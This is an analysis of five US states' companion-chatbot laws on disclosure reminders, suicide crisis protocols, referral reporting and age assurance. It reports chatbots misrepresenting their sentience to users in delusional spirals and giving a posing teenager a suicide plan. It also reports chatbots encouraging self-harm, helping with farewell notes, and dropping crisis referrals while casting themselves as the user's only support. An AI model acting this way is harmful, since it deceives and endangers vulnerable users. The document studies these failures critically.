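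Georgia's reference to sentience may matter more than its ban on claims to be human. A chatbot that says it is conscious and in love has not claimed to be human, so Washington's ban may not cover it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people whose chatbot use had involved delusions. All 19 treated the chatbot as a person, 15 expressed romantic interest in it, and all received messages that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. The paper concluded that these beliefs played a key role in how deeply people became involved. The study covered only people who had come to harm, so it cannot show how often such messages are harmless.

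### Claims to be a therapist

Hawaii and Georgia also restrict claims about professional care. In Hawaii, an operator may not "cause or program" a companion to make any statement indicating that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Georgia bars operators from knowingly and intentionally causing or programming a chatbot to represent that it is licensed, certified or otherwise authorised to provide such care, or medical or counselling services.

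Suppose a companion tells a user that its makers built it to treat depression as a psychologist would. That probably breaks Hawaii's rule, but not Georgia's, because the companion hasn't claimed a licence or other authorisation. If it instead claims to be a licensed cardiologist, Georgia's rule covers the claim but Hawaii's doesn't, because cardiology isn't mental health care.

Language models also produce such claims without anyone planning them. Under Georgia's law, an operator would then have a good defence, because it did not act knowingly and intentionally. Under Hawaii's law, the operator would have to argue that it did not "cause" the statement, which is a weaker defence, particularly if it wrote a character called Dr Anna and let the model make up her career.

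Hawaii's rule has no exception for licensed providers, while Georgia exempts operators who are lawfully authorised to provide the services. Read literally, Hawaii's rule would prevent a Honolulu clinic from building an AI companion for its patients that truthfully describes its purpose.

SB 243, Article 47 and HB 2225 have no rule of this kind. An earlier version of HB 2225, Washington's law, would have required a notice that the chatbot is not a health care professional whenever someone sought medical or mental health advice, but the legislature removed that requirement. The final law may still cover a chatbot's claim to be a licensed therapist, because the claim implies that the speaker is human. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight other state laws specifically on mental health chatbots, beginning with those of Nevada, Utah and Illinois.

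### Whether reminders work

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York legislator Alex Bores argued that people begin to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't, and that interrupting them with a reminder breaks the growing attachment. The University of British Columbia's research summary *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) gives a different reason for reminders, which is that some users do not know chatbots aren't real.

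There is stronger evidence for telling people who think a chatbot is human that it is a machine than for reminding people who already know. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, researchers randomly assigned participants to a human partner or a fictional character created by a language model, and varied whether they said the partner was a human or an AI. In deep conversations, the AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when participants thought it was human. This supports the approach of Hawaii and California, which require a notice where someone would otherwise be misled.

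The closest test of Hawaii's persistent disclaimer is a preregistered experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng et al., 2026). Each of the 2,610 adult participants discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human", some saw stronger warnings, and a control group saw none. The plain banner had no detectable effect on trust, willingness to use the chatbot again, or how far people thought themselves in the right. The estimated effect on that last belief was 0.05 standard deviations, and the study was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.15. Warnings that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong did reduce trust, but they didn't make people more willing to repair the quarrel.

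Those participants presumably knew from the start that they were using an AI, and each had only one short conversation, so the result is weak evidence about a lonely teenager who has been talking to a companion for more than two months. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found signs that people ignore banners, though it tested warnings that AI-generated information might be wrong. Participants rated the influence of a banner at the top of the screen at 3.11 on average, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People who saw no disclaimer could hardly rate its influence meaningfully, so the comparison only weakly supports the idea that people ignore banners.

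Reminders may have more effect when they are part of the conversation. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15, and their parents, two chats about a pupil whose classmates had ignored her ideas. In one, the chatbot was warm and promised always to be there. In the other, it gave similar advice in a neutral tone and pointed out that AI has no feelings. The adolescents rated their emotional closeness to the warm chatbot at 3.62 out of 5 and to the neutral one at 2.83, but there was no statistically significant difference in how helpful they found the two.

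That is a substantial difference, but the reminder may have contributed little to it, because the two chatbots differed in their whole manner. The adolescents also only read the chats. Two-thirds of those who expressed a view preferred the warm chatbot, and this group had worse family relationships and more anxiety on average than those who preferred the neutral one. *CompanionSim* (2026), which used simulated conversations, came closer to isolating the effect of reminders. It found that when a chatbot said it was an AI, people liked it less and had less trust in its competence. It did not report a similar fall in emotional trust, which is probably closer to attachment.

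Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminders can do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the paper. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so cannot judge them or gossip about them. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder might strengthen the bond it is supposed to weaken. They warn that a reminder might also make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

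The first part of this argument rests on several studies, which found that people formed strong attachments to companions they knew were not human. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' accounts of companion chatbots, describes a related pattern in which users relied emotionally on a companion while judging themselves for depending on it. The claim about confiding is more doubtful. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports an experiment in which people revealed more when they thought the chatbot was human, the opposite of what would follow from the argument.

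The claim about distress is plausible but untested. Users already know that they are talking to a machine, but repeated reminders could still hurt them, just as an hourly message that her husband is dead could hurt a widow. The opinion paper reports no experiment, and none of the studies described above measured distress after repeated reminders or followed companion users who received them for weeks. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research into when to send reminders and when to pause them, and don't argue for abolishing them.

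The statutes give operators little freedom to delay a reminder. In New York, Washington and Georgia, the intervals are maximums, so an operator may send a reminder early but may not postpone one because a user has just started to talk about a bereavement. The same is true of Hawaii's hourly option for minors. Hawaii's persistent disclaimer never interrupts the conversation, but it closely resembles the banner that had no detectable effect on the adults Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

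## Responding to users at risk of suicide or self-harm

All five states require operators to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting and responding to users' statements about suicide or self-harm. The protocol applies to users of every age. Its main part is the crisis referral, a message that directs the user to a service such as 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline.

California, New York, Washington and Georgia forbid operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), the section of Article 47 on crises, makes it "unlawful" to provide a companion without one. Hawaii requires operators to adopt a protocol but does not make having one a condition of offering the chatbot. An operator without a protocol breaks the law in all five states, but outside Hawaii,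 offering the chatbot is itself unlawful, which gives the state a stronger case for asking a court to shut it down.

The table compares the steps of the procedure. A dash means that the law has no such requirement.

| Step | Hawaii (Act 248) | California (SB 243 and Adam's Law) | New York (Article 47) | Washington (HB 2225) | Georgia (SB 540) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Evidence-based methods | Evidence-based methods | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable methods, including for eating disorders | Reasonable methods, including for self-harm related to eating disorders |
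| Prevent harmful replies | Only encouragement to injure others seriously | Suicide and self-harm content | – | Encouragement of self-harm, or instructions for it | Encouragement, instructions or normalisation |
| Refer | Reasonable efforts | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | On detection | Yes | Yes |
| Escalate | – | For children, from July 2027 | – | – | For repeated or severe signs |
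| Record | Number of referrals | Number of referrals; some children's conversations | – | Number of referrals | Number of referrals |
| Report | To the health department | To the Office of Suicide Prevention | – | To the public | To the public |

A single message with the 988 number would satisfy all five states' referral rules. The rules differ when an operator fails to detect that a user is at risk. Hawaii requires only "reasonable efforts" to refer, and New York requires a referral "upon detection", so an operator with a sound detector doesn't break either law when it occasionally misses someone. California requires an operator's protocol to provide a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, with no such qualification. A Californian who got no referral could argue that the operator broke the law. The operator would answer that its duty was to maintain a protocol, which it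 did.

### Which messages trigger the protocol

Hawaii requires a protocol for responding to "user prompts regarding suicidal ideation or self-harm", which is broader than the other states' wording. Suppose a mother asks her companion chatbot how to talk to a son who has said he wants to die. Only Hawaii's rule clearly applies to her, because her prompt is about suicidal thoughts but she has not expressed any of her own.

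Washington and Georgia extend detection to eating disorders. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*, the budget bill that created Article 47, defines self-harm as intentional self-injury, with or without intent to cause death. Washington uses the same definition but also requires operators to identify eating disorders. If a girl writes that she has eaten nothing for days and is proud of it, the operator's methods should detect this in Washington and Georgia, but in New York the operator could argue that she has not injured herself. Hawaii and California do not define self-harm.

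Georgia's protocol must identify expressions of "severe harm", which the law defines as significant injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. This definition leaves out a user who writes that he would like to fall asleep and never wake up, because he has not described an injury. A court would probably still find that the law covers him, because the protocol must also address "related emotional crises".

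### What "evidence-based methods" could mean

Hawaii and California require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and neither state defines the phrase. California's requirement is in section 22603(d) of SB 243, though Tobey and colleagues attribute the requirement to Hawaii alone. Hawaii's law includes it among the operator's crisis duties and extends it to the risk of self-harm. California's law puts it in the section on annual reports, so a California operator might argue that it governs only the figures in the report. That argument is weak because the sentence creates a separate duty and doesn't mention the report.

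One candidate is a questionnaire that researchers have validated against clinicians' assessments or later suicide attempts. The widely used Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale, for example, grades suicidal thoughts on five levels. The first is a wish to be dead, the second is a general thought of killing oneself, and the top two involve some intent to act. A companion could ask the scale's questions during a conversation, but it would need some reason to start asking, and users may answer a chatbot playing a romantic partner differently than they would answer a nurse.

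The other candidate is an automated classifier, software that scans messages and flags those that suggest suicidal thoughts. It can check every conversation without asking the user anything. The evidence for a classifier comes from comparing its decisions with clinicians' assessments of the same conversations.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen real conversations without knowing how the detector, a language model, had classified them. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The detector had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 54% to 100%. An operator would need many more labelled conversations to show that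 its detector finds at least nine in ten users at risk.

Simulated conversations can make up for the shortage of real cases. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used 90 of them. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and four language models also judged them. An operator could run this kind of test before launch, and it covers the chatbot's whole response as well as its ability to notice risk. However, simulated users may be easier to understand than real ones. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and degrees of danger, and Ash's separate safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in that code.

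Clinicians' judgements are also an imperfect standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply in a mental health conversation was desirable.

The phrase "measuring suicidal ideation" fits a questionnaire better than a classifier, but a rule that covers every conversation can hardly work without automated detection. The safest course is probably to use a classifier tested on clinician-labelled conversations, and to ask anyone it flags questions from a validated scale. An untested list of alarming words would be hard to defend as evidence-based.

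### Why most alerts are false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few users are at risk. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a chatbot with the same rate has 1 million weekly users, and its detector flags 90% of the users at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

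Of the 1 million users, 1,500 are at risk. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. About 12% of the 11,335 alerts are therefore correct. In general, if *p* is the share of users at risk, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of correct alerts is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The last row assumes a second check of each alert that confirms 90% of the true cases and dismisses 95% of the false alarms.

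| Share of users at risk | Sensitivity and specificity | Correct alerts per million users | False alarms per million users | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 90% and 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 90% and 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 1% | 90% and 99% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.15% | 90% and 99%, then a second check | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

About 55% of the alerts from Stamatis and colleagues' detector were correct, mostly because only 1% of the conversations in their sample involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If that share were 0.15%, OpenAI's figure, and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 15% of alerts would be correct.

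OpenAI called the 0.15% figure an initial estimate and warned that small differences in measurement can change such numbers considerably. The figure also comes from ChatGPT, a general assistant, and people who seek out a companion may be lonelier or more distressed than the average ChatGPT user. It counts only signs of planning or intent, while the statutes also cover suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rate that matters to a companion operator is therefore probably higher, perhaps much higher, but it would have to exceed about 1.1% for most of this detector's alerts to be correct.

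The calculation above assumes one decision per user per week, but many detectors check every message, which creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and someone sends 200 in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the errors are independent.

12% is high enough to justify a referral. A user who gets the 988 number by mistake can ignore it, while a missed referral might lead to a death, so it makes sense to set the detector to catch more people even if it raises more false alarms. False alarms can still do harm, though. A widow who gets a hotline number every time she mentions her husband's suicide may stop mentioning it.

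Operators need better evidence before taking stronger measures. If an operator called the police on each of those 11,335 users, it would send officers to the homes of almost 10,000 people who were not at risk. Locking an account or alerting a child's parents, which Adam's Law will sometimes require, has the same problem. A second check by direct questions or a trained reviewer removes most of the false alarms, but in the table's example it also raises the number of missed users from 150 to 285. An operator should therefore send the referral at the first alert, so that those 135 extra people still get it, and reserve the stronger measures for confirmed cases.

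### How chatbots answer suicidal users

Leading chatbots now almost always give a referral when a user plainly states suicidal thoughts. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Clinicians adapted the opening messages from the Columbia scale, and the messages ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. The chatbot's first reply urged the user to seek outside help in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

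Chatbots respond less well when users do not state the danger outright. The research nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 multi-turn conversations and found newer models far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). But most were too willing to help with farewell notes and similar writing tasks even when the user's distress should have been apparent. A request for a farewell note may well be an expression of suicidal ideation under these statutes, so an operator that detects only direct statements is also taking a legal risk.

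Earlier tests found a different failure in longer conversations. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the one model tested appeared to withdraw from simulated users as they disclosed more risk factors. OpenAI later reported that its newest models kept to the desired behaviour more than 95% of the time in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. This is weaker evidence than an outside test because the company defined the desired behaviour itself.

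The results also depend on how people reach the model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 30 questions about suicide. It put each question to each model 100 times through the company's own consumer service and 100 times through its API, the direct connection that other companies use to build products on a model. Clinicians had already rated how dangerous each question was to answer. The models directly answered the most dangerous questions 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time in the consumer service. For the next most dangerous group, the figures were 80.1% through the API and 48.4% in the consumer service.

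The study counted some good answers as direct, such as telling someone with suicidal thoughts to call 988. For the most dangerous questions, however, the difference between the API and the app matters a great deal to a start-up that builds its companion on another company's model. The start-up is probably the operator under Act 248, but it does not automatically get the safeguards of that company's own app. Cantor and colleagues used no system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), so a start-up that writes a good one should do better than their API figures.

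The evidence on teenagers is more worrying. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time, including a step-by-step suicide plan. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) tested whether ten therapy and companion bots would endorse harmful or ill-advised ideas from three fictional teenagers in distress. The choice of bots makes the study more relevant to these laws than tests of general assistants. However, the sample is small and the results were published in August 2025, so they may not describe today's products.

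*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The answers are self-reported, so some respondents may have misread or misremembered what the chatbot wrote. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect first replies in Nepal and colleagues' test, unless much of the harm happens later in a conversation or in products they did not test.

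### When the user refuses help

Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's details while searching online about suicide go on to call. Their simulated user therefore refused each referral, up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, continuing through an average of only 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of 10. For all five chatbots tested in two versions, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

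A chatbot can be persistent without providing good care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Hardly any chatbot tried to find out why the user was refusing. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2% asked what stood in the way, although suicide prevention courses for the general public teach people to ask this.

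The chatbots that gave up soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's support (the correlation was −0.80). One of them answered the first refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." This ought to concern companion operators in particular, because the study tested general models without any instructions about character, and a product instructed to be a devoted friend will probably show this pattern more strongly.

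Georgia is the only one of the five states that requires escalation for users of all ages. An operator's protocol must include "escalation procedures for repeated or severe crisis indicators", but the statute does not specify those procedures. An operator might have the chatbot ask direct questions about safety, offer to connect the user to 988, or hand the conversation to a trained person, but merely repeating the same hotline number would hardly be escalation. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado and Oregon also require escalation, and that Oregon's operators must base further intervention on clinical best practices.

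Recognising repeated signs across chats requires a product to retain information from earlier ones. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. A Georgia companion operator has less excuse for missing repeated signs, because a product meets the state's definition only if it retains information from earlier interactions. A product that can store a user's personal details can also store her statements about dying.

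Hawaii, New York and Washington have no express escalation rule. An operator there could send one referral, accept the user's refusal and keep chatting about medieval history, as the simulated user in Nepal and colleagues' script proposed. Hawaii's "reasonable efforts" requirement may allow the state to object if a user keeps returning to suicide or self-harm and never sees the referral again.

### Encouraging self-harm or violence

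Washington requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or describing how to commit it. Georgia's rule also covers content that normalises severe harm, which might include a companion's statement that suicide is an understandable choice. California's protocol must prevent suicide and self-harm content in general.

Act 248 has no equally direct rule about self-harm. The operator must adopt a protocol for responding to suicidal users, and its annual report must describe any protocols that prohibit replies promoting suicide or self-harm. This reporting duty implies that operators will have such prohibitions, but the act does not expressly require them. A state lawyer would argue that a protocol that lets the companion encourage suicide does not meet the requirement to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. That argument would very probably succeed,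 though it is odd that the legislature left the point to inference when it wrote an express rule about violence towards others.

That rule requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a companion from generating outputs that encourage a user to cause "serious bodily injury" to another person. Hawaii's penal code defines this as injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or that causes serious permanent disfigurement or the long-term loss of a bodily function. If a man tells his companion that he wants to hurt his brother-in-law, the rule plainly covers a reply that urges him to use a knife, but probably not one that urges him to slap his brother-in-law.

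The duty covers only what the companion generates, so the operator does not have to detect violent threats, refer the man to anyone or warn his brother-in-law. Georgia's law goes further. Its definition of severe harm includes significant physical injury due to threats of violence, and operators must have a protocol for identifying expressions of that harm and referring the user to help. The law's example of a referral is a suicide lifeline, which may not suit someone who is planning an assault.

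### Records, reports and published protocols

An operator has to log its referrals to count them. The first California law and the laws of Hawaii, Washington and Georgia require only the total number of referrals and a description of the protocol, and none requires the operator to keep the conversations. Adam's Law adds a duty to preserve certain records for at least three years. This duty applies when the operator has acted on an imminent threat to a child, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed as a result of conversations with the chatbot.

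| State | Who receives the referral count | When the duty begins | Does the operator have to publish its protocol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | The public, on the website and in the app | 1 January 2027 | Yes, in detail |
| California | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data online | 1 July 2027 | Yes, in detail, since 1 January 2026 |
| Georgia | The public, on the website and in the app | 1 July 2027 | Yes, as a plain-language summary |
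| Hawaii | Behavioural health administration of the health department | 1 January 2028 | No |
| New York | Nobody, under Article 47 | – | No |

California's first reports must cover the preceding calendar year, so operators should have been counting since 1 January 2026. Washington's law also requires operators to disclose the number of referrals "in the preceding calendar year", and it gives no later start date for this disclosure. Read literally, it requires operators to publish a figure for 2026 as soon as it takes effect on 1 January 2027, even though they had no duty under Washington law to count in 2026. Operators that also serve California should already have the figure. Georgia's first annual count may also have to cover a period before its law takes effect, because the law sets no deadline within the year.

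Hawaii and California both require operators to describe the protocols that govern their chatbots' replies. California's law refers to protocols that prohibit a response "about suicidal ideation or actions", which could cover even a helpful response. Hawaii's refers to responses "promoting" suicide or self-harm, which is almost certainly what California's legislature meant too. California operators should not treat the wording as a reason to make their chatbots refuse to discuss suicide.

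### Why referral counts are hard to compare

Suppose two operators each have 1 million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk. One uses the detector described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and sends 11,335 referrals. The other sets its detector more strictly, with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, and sends about 2,200. The first operator sends about five times as many referrals even though both have the same number of users at risk, so someone comparing the counts could wrongly conclude that its product attracts or even creates more suicidal users. It also misses fewer people at risk, 150 compared with 300.

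Real data show the same effect. Stamatis and colleagues ran their detector four times on each of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. It flagged 576 conversations at least once but only 258 at least three times. An operator could therefore more than halve its count from the same conversations by requiring three flags instead of one.

An operator's count of referrals also depends on what it treats as a referral. Ash has two safeguards, the separate classifier and the conversational model. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the model had offered crisis resources. An operator that counted only the messages its classifier triggered would leave out all 77.

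Repeated referrals distort the count further. In Nepal and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended outside help about eleven times before the change of subject, once at the start and then after almost every refusal, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so about once. If each message counts, Gemini's total would be about eleven times Claude's for the same conversations. None of the four reporting laws specifies whether operators should count messages, conversations or people. They also don't specify whether to count only users in the state, so one company might report a national figure and another a local one.

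A count would be easier to interpret alongside the number of users and the detector's error rates. Hawaii and California limit reports to the items their statutes list. An operator could probably include error rates in the description of its detection protocol, but neither list includes the number of users. Georgia and Washington have no such limit, so an operator there can publish both figures with its count.

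## Working out which users are minors

Act 248's rules for minors apply only if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under 18. The act doesn't require operators to find out, and neither do SB 243 and Washington's HB 2225. Article 48 and Adam's Law require age assurance (any method of establishing a user's age or age range), and Georgia's SB 540 requires it for sexually explicit features. Article 47 has no separate rules for minors, so an operator can follow it without knowing users' ages.

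### What an operator has to know

SB 243 is the least demanding. Its duties are owed to a user whom the operator "knows is a minor", according to the summary in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). An operator that never asks about age will seldom know. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so deleting the age field from a sign-up form to avoid the answers would be risky. But a company that merely doesn't investigate has a good defence.

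Washington's HB 2225 also applies its rules for minors when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, but it extends them to any chatbot "directed to minors". For a product aimed at the general public, its standard is no higher than California's.

Hawaii adds "reasonable certainty", which covers an operator that has strong evidence of a user's age but no confirmation. Georgia's standard, "knows or reasonably should have known", is broader because it also covers an operator that hasn't examined the evidence, if a careful operator would have. In Hawaii, that operator could argue that it was not certain of the user's age.

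Georgia applies this standard to only some of its rules. It requires screen-time tools only for accounts "known to belong to minor users", and sets no knowledge standard for its rule against techniques such as unpredictable rewards "directed to a minor".

The table applies the four standards to three users of a general-audience companion and shows whether the rules for minors would apply.

| Law | States an age of 15 | Mentions ninth-grade homework | Scored by an age model as 60% likely to be under 18 |
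|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| HB 2225 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Act 248 | Yes | Only with more evidence | No |
| SB 540 | Yes | Probably, if the signs recur | Unclear |

The first user is an easy case if she enters her age at sign-up. If she only mentions it in a chat, the operator might argue that no employee read the message, but that argument is weak if the companion stores her age and brings it up the next day. The operator would need to look at the context to recognize an adult who is writing dialogue for a 15-year-old character.

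Ninth-graders are usually 14 or 15, but parents and teachers also talk about ninth-grade homework, so one mention of it proves little. If the second user also complains about his curfew and asks for help with a note to his form teacher, Hawaii's standard is probably met, provided the operator has noticed. Georgia's is probably met even if the operator hasn't noticed, because a careful operator would have.

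If the age model is well calibrated, four in ten people with the third user's score are adults, so the score gives the operator neither knowledge nor reasonable certainty that the user is a minor. Georgia could argue that a reasonable operator would have followed up on the score with a question or a second check. An operator that runs no age model has no score for the state to cite, though this advantage may disappear if age models become standard in the industry.

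The technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked California to adopt an actual-knowledge standard in its separate rules on social media feeds, citing constitutional problems with age verification. The Reason Foundation objected that even "knows", the word in HB 2225, pushes operators towards verifying age. This objection seems overstated for a general-audience product, since an operator that doesn't check users' ages will usually have fewer duties, and it fits Georgia's standard better.

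### Georgia's check before sexual content

From July 2027, Georgia requires operators to use a "commercially reasonable" age assurance method before allowing access to any feature that may generate sexually explicit content. The method must be proportionate to the risk. The law's examples are age estimation, assurance based on the user's account, and identity checks "where necessary".

If a companion has no separate adult mode and its filters sometimes fail, the state could argue that its ordinary chat is a feature that "may generate" explicit content, and that every user therefore needs an age check. The operator would answer that the rule is about features that permit explicit content, which is the more natural reading.

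The clause doesn't expressly require the operator to turn minors away. But once a check shows that a user is 16, the operator knows the user is a minor, and Georgia's other rules for minors apply.

### New York's ban unless the operator has checked

Article 48 reverses the usual position by keeping "unsafe AI companion features" off for users of unknown age. Under section 1801, an operator may provide these features to a New York user only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this.

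This is harder to interpret because a minor counts as a covered minor only when the operator has "actual knowledge" of the user's age. An operator that doesn't know its users' ages has no covered minors, so it automatically meets the first condition. It still fails the second because it has not used a permitted method.

Section 1804 suggests that an inconclusive check is not enough, because it refers to a determination of the user's "minor or adult status". An operator might argue otherwise, since it would have used a permitted method and still have no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. But the definition is probably better read as protecting an operator that checks properly and gets a wrong answer. If a permitted method identifies a 16-year-old as an adult, the operator has not broken the ban. If she later tells the chatbot her real age, the operator has actual knowledge and must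 switch the features off.

The permitted methods come from Article 45, New York's law on addictive social media feeds. The attorney general issued final rules under it on 28 July 2026. They take effect on 25 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026), a law firm's summary, while Article 48 starts on 1 January. For those 24 days, section 1804 lets operators use any reasonable method that:

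- guards against circumvention and keeps little of the information collected;
- accepts a user's own statement of age only if the user claims to be a minor; and
- is one of at least two on offer, of which one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

In New York, providers must offer a choice of age-assurance methods, but only until the rules apply. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* describes this less exactly, as a requirement to employ multiple methods. The rules generally don't require a choice, as the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* notes, although an operator that uses government identification must generally offer an alternative.

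ZwillGen describes three kinds of age check under the rules. Estimation uses a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example from a selfie. Inference uses other verified information, such as the history of an email address. Verification uses identification or official records. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year.

The rules also let an operator presume that a user is an adult if every method it offers for checking age gives an inconclusive result and it has no actual knowledge that the user is a minor. In that case, the operator may be able to turn the features on.

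### California's age signal

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) requires a device's operating system to ask whoever sets it up for the age or birth date of its main user. The operating system must send apps a signal placing that user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over. An app's developer must request the signal when someone downloads and launches the app. GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025), a bill tracker's copy of the act, gives 1 January 2027 as the start date. For devices set up before then, operating system providers have until July 2027 to add the age question.

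The act doesn't require anyone to verify the answer. If a parent sets up the phone and answers truthfully, the signal will be right. But if a 14-year-old sets up his own phone and claims to be 30, or a child borrows her mother's tablet, every app on the device will probably receive a signal that the user is an adult.

A developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. It must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless it has "clear and convincing" information to the contrary. Under amendments signed in September 2026, that information also counts as actual knowledge (GovBuddy, *AB 1856*, 2026). If a phone's signal indicates an adult but the user enters an age of 15 in her profile, the profile probably prevails. A 60% score from an age model would not override the signal. A developer that tries in good faith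 to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong.

Adam's Law builds on this system. According to GovBuddy's copy of the text, operators can either determine each user's age from the signal or apply the protections for children to everyone. The second option avoids age checks but is unattractive for a companion, because long-term memory would stay off unless the operator actually knew that the user was an adult. Even an operator that bans children must choose one of these options and publish a description of how it complies.

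If the signal can't establish a user's age, an operator that chose the first option must rely on a determination under California's law on addictive feeds. That law's test, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Health and Safety Code*, is whether an operator has "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor". Website-only companions will often need this fallback, because the final version of AB 1856 does not extend the signal to browsers and websites. The California Department of Justice's *SB976 Proposed Regulations* would treat the signal as actual knowledge under the feeds law too.

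The duty to determine age appears to begin on 1 January 2027, six months before the protections that depend on it, because those protections have a postponed start date and the duty does not.

### Hawaii's finding and the privacy dispute

The Hawaii State Legislature found that AI regulation should "proactively avoid" the mandatory collection of data such as identity documents for age verification, so Act 248 requires no age check. If the state argued that an operator should have asked users for identification, the operator could cite this finding.

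None of the other four states requires every user to show an identity document. Among the laws that require age assurance, California's is the closest to Hawaii's position, because the app receives a signal that gives only the user's age bracket and nobody has to upload a document. New York and Georgia both allow identity checks, but New York generally requires an alternative.

Hawaii's finding doesn't stop an operator from choosing to ask for documents, and the act sets no limits on keeping them. A company that checks passports nationwide would have to delete a New York user's data immediately, but Act 248 would not require it to delete a Hawaii user's data.

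| Law | When age assurance is required | Limits on age data |
|---|---|---|
| Act 248, SB 243 and HB 2225 | Never | None specific to age data |
| SB 540 | Before sexually explicit features | No sale or other use; deletion within 24 hours, or longer if another law permits |
| Article 48 | Before any "unsafe" feature | No other use; deletion immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires the data |
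| Adam's Law, using the signal | For all users, unless everyone gets the protections for children | No sharing with third parties for purposes that AB 1043 does not require; no deletion deadline |
| Adam's Law, using the fallback | When the signal fails | Use only for legal compliance; deletion immediately after use, with exceptions for other laws |

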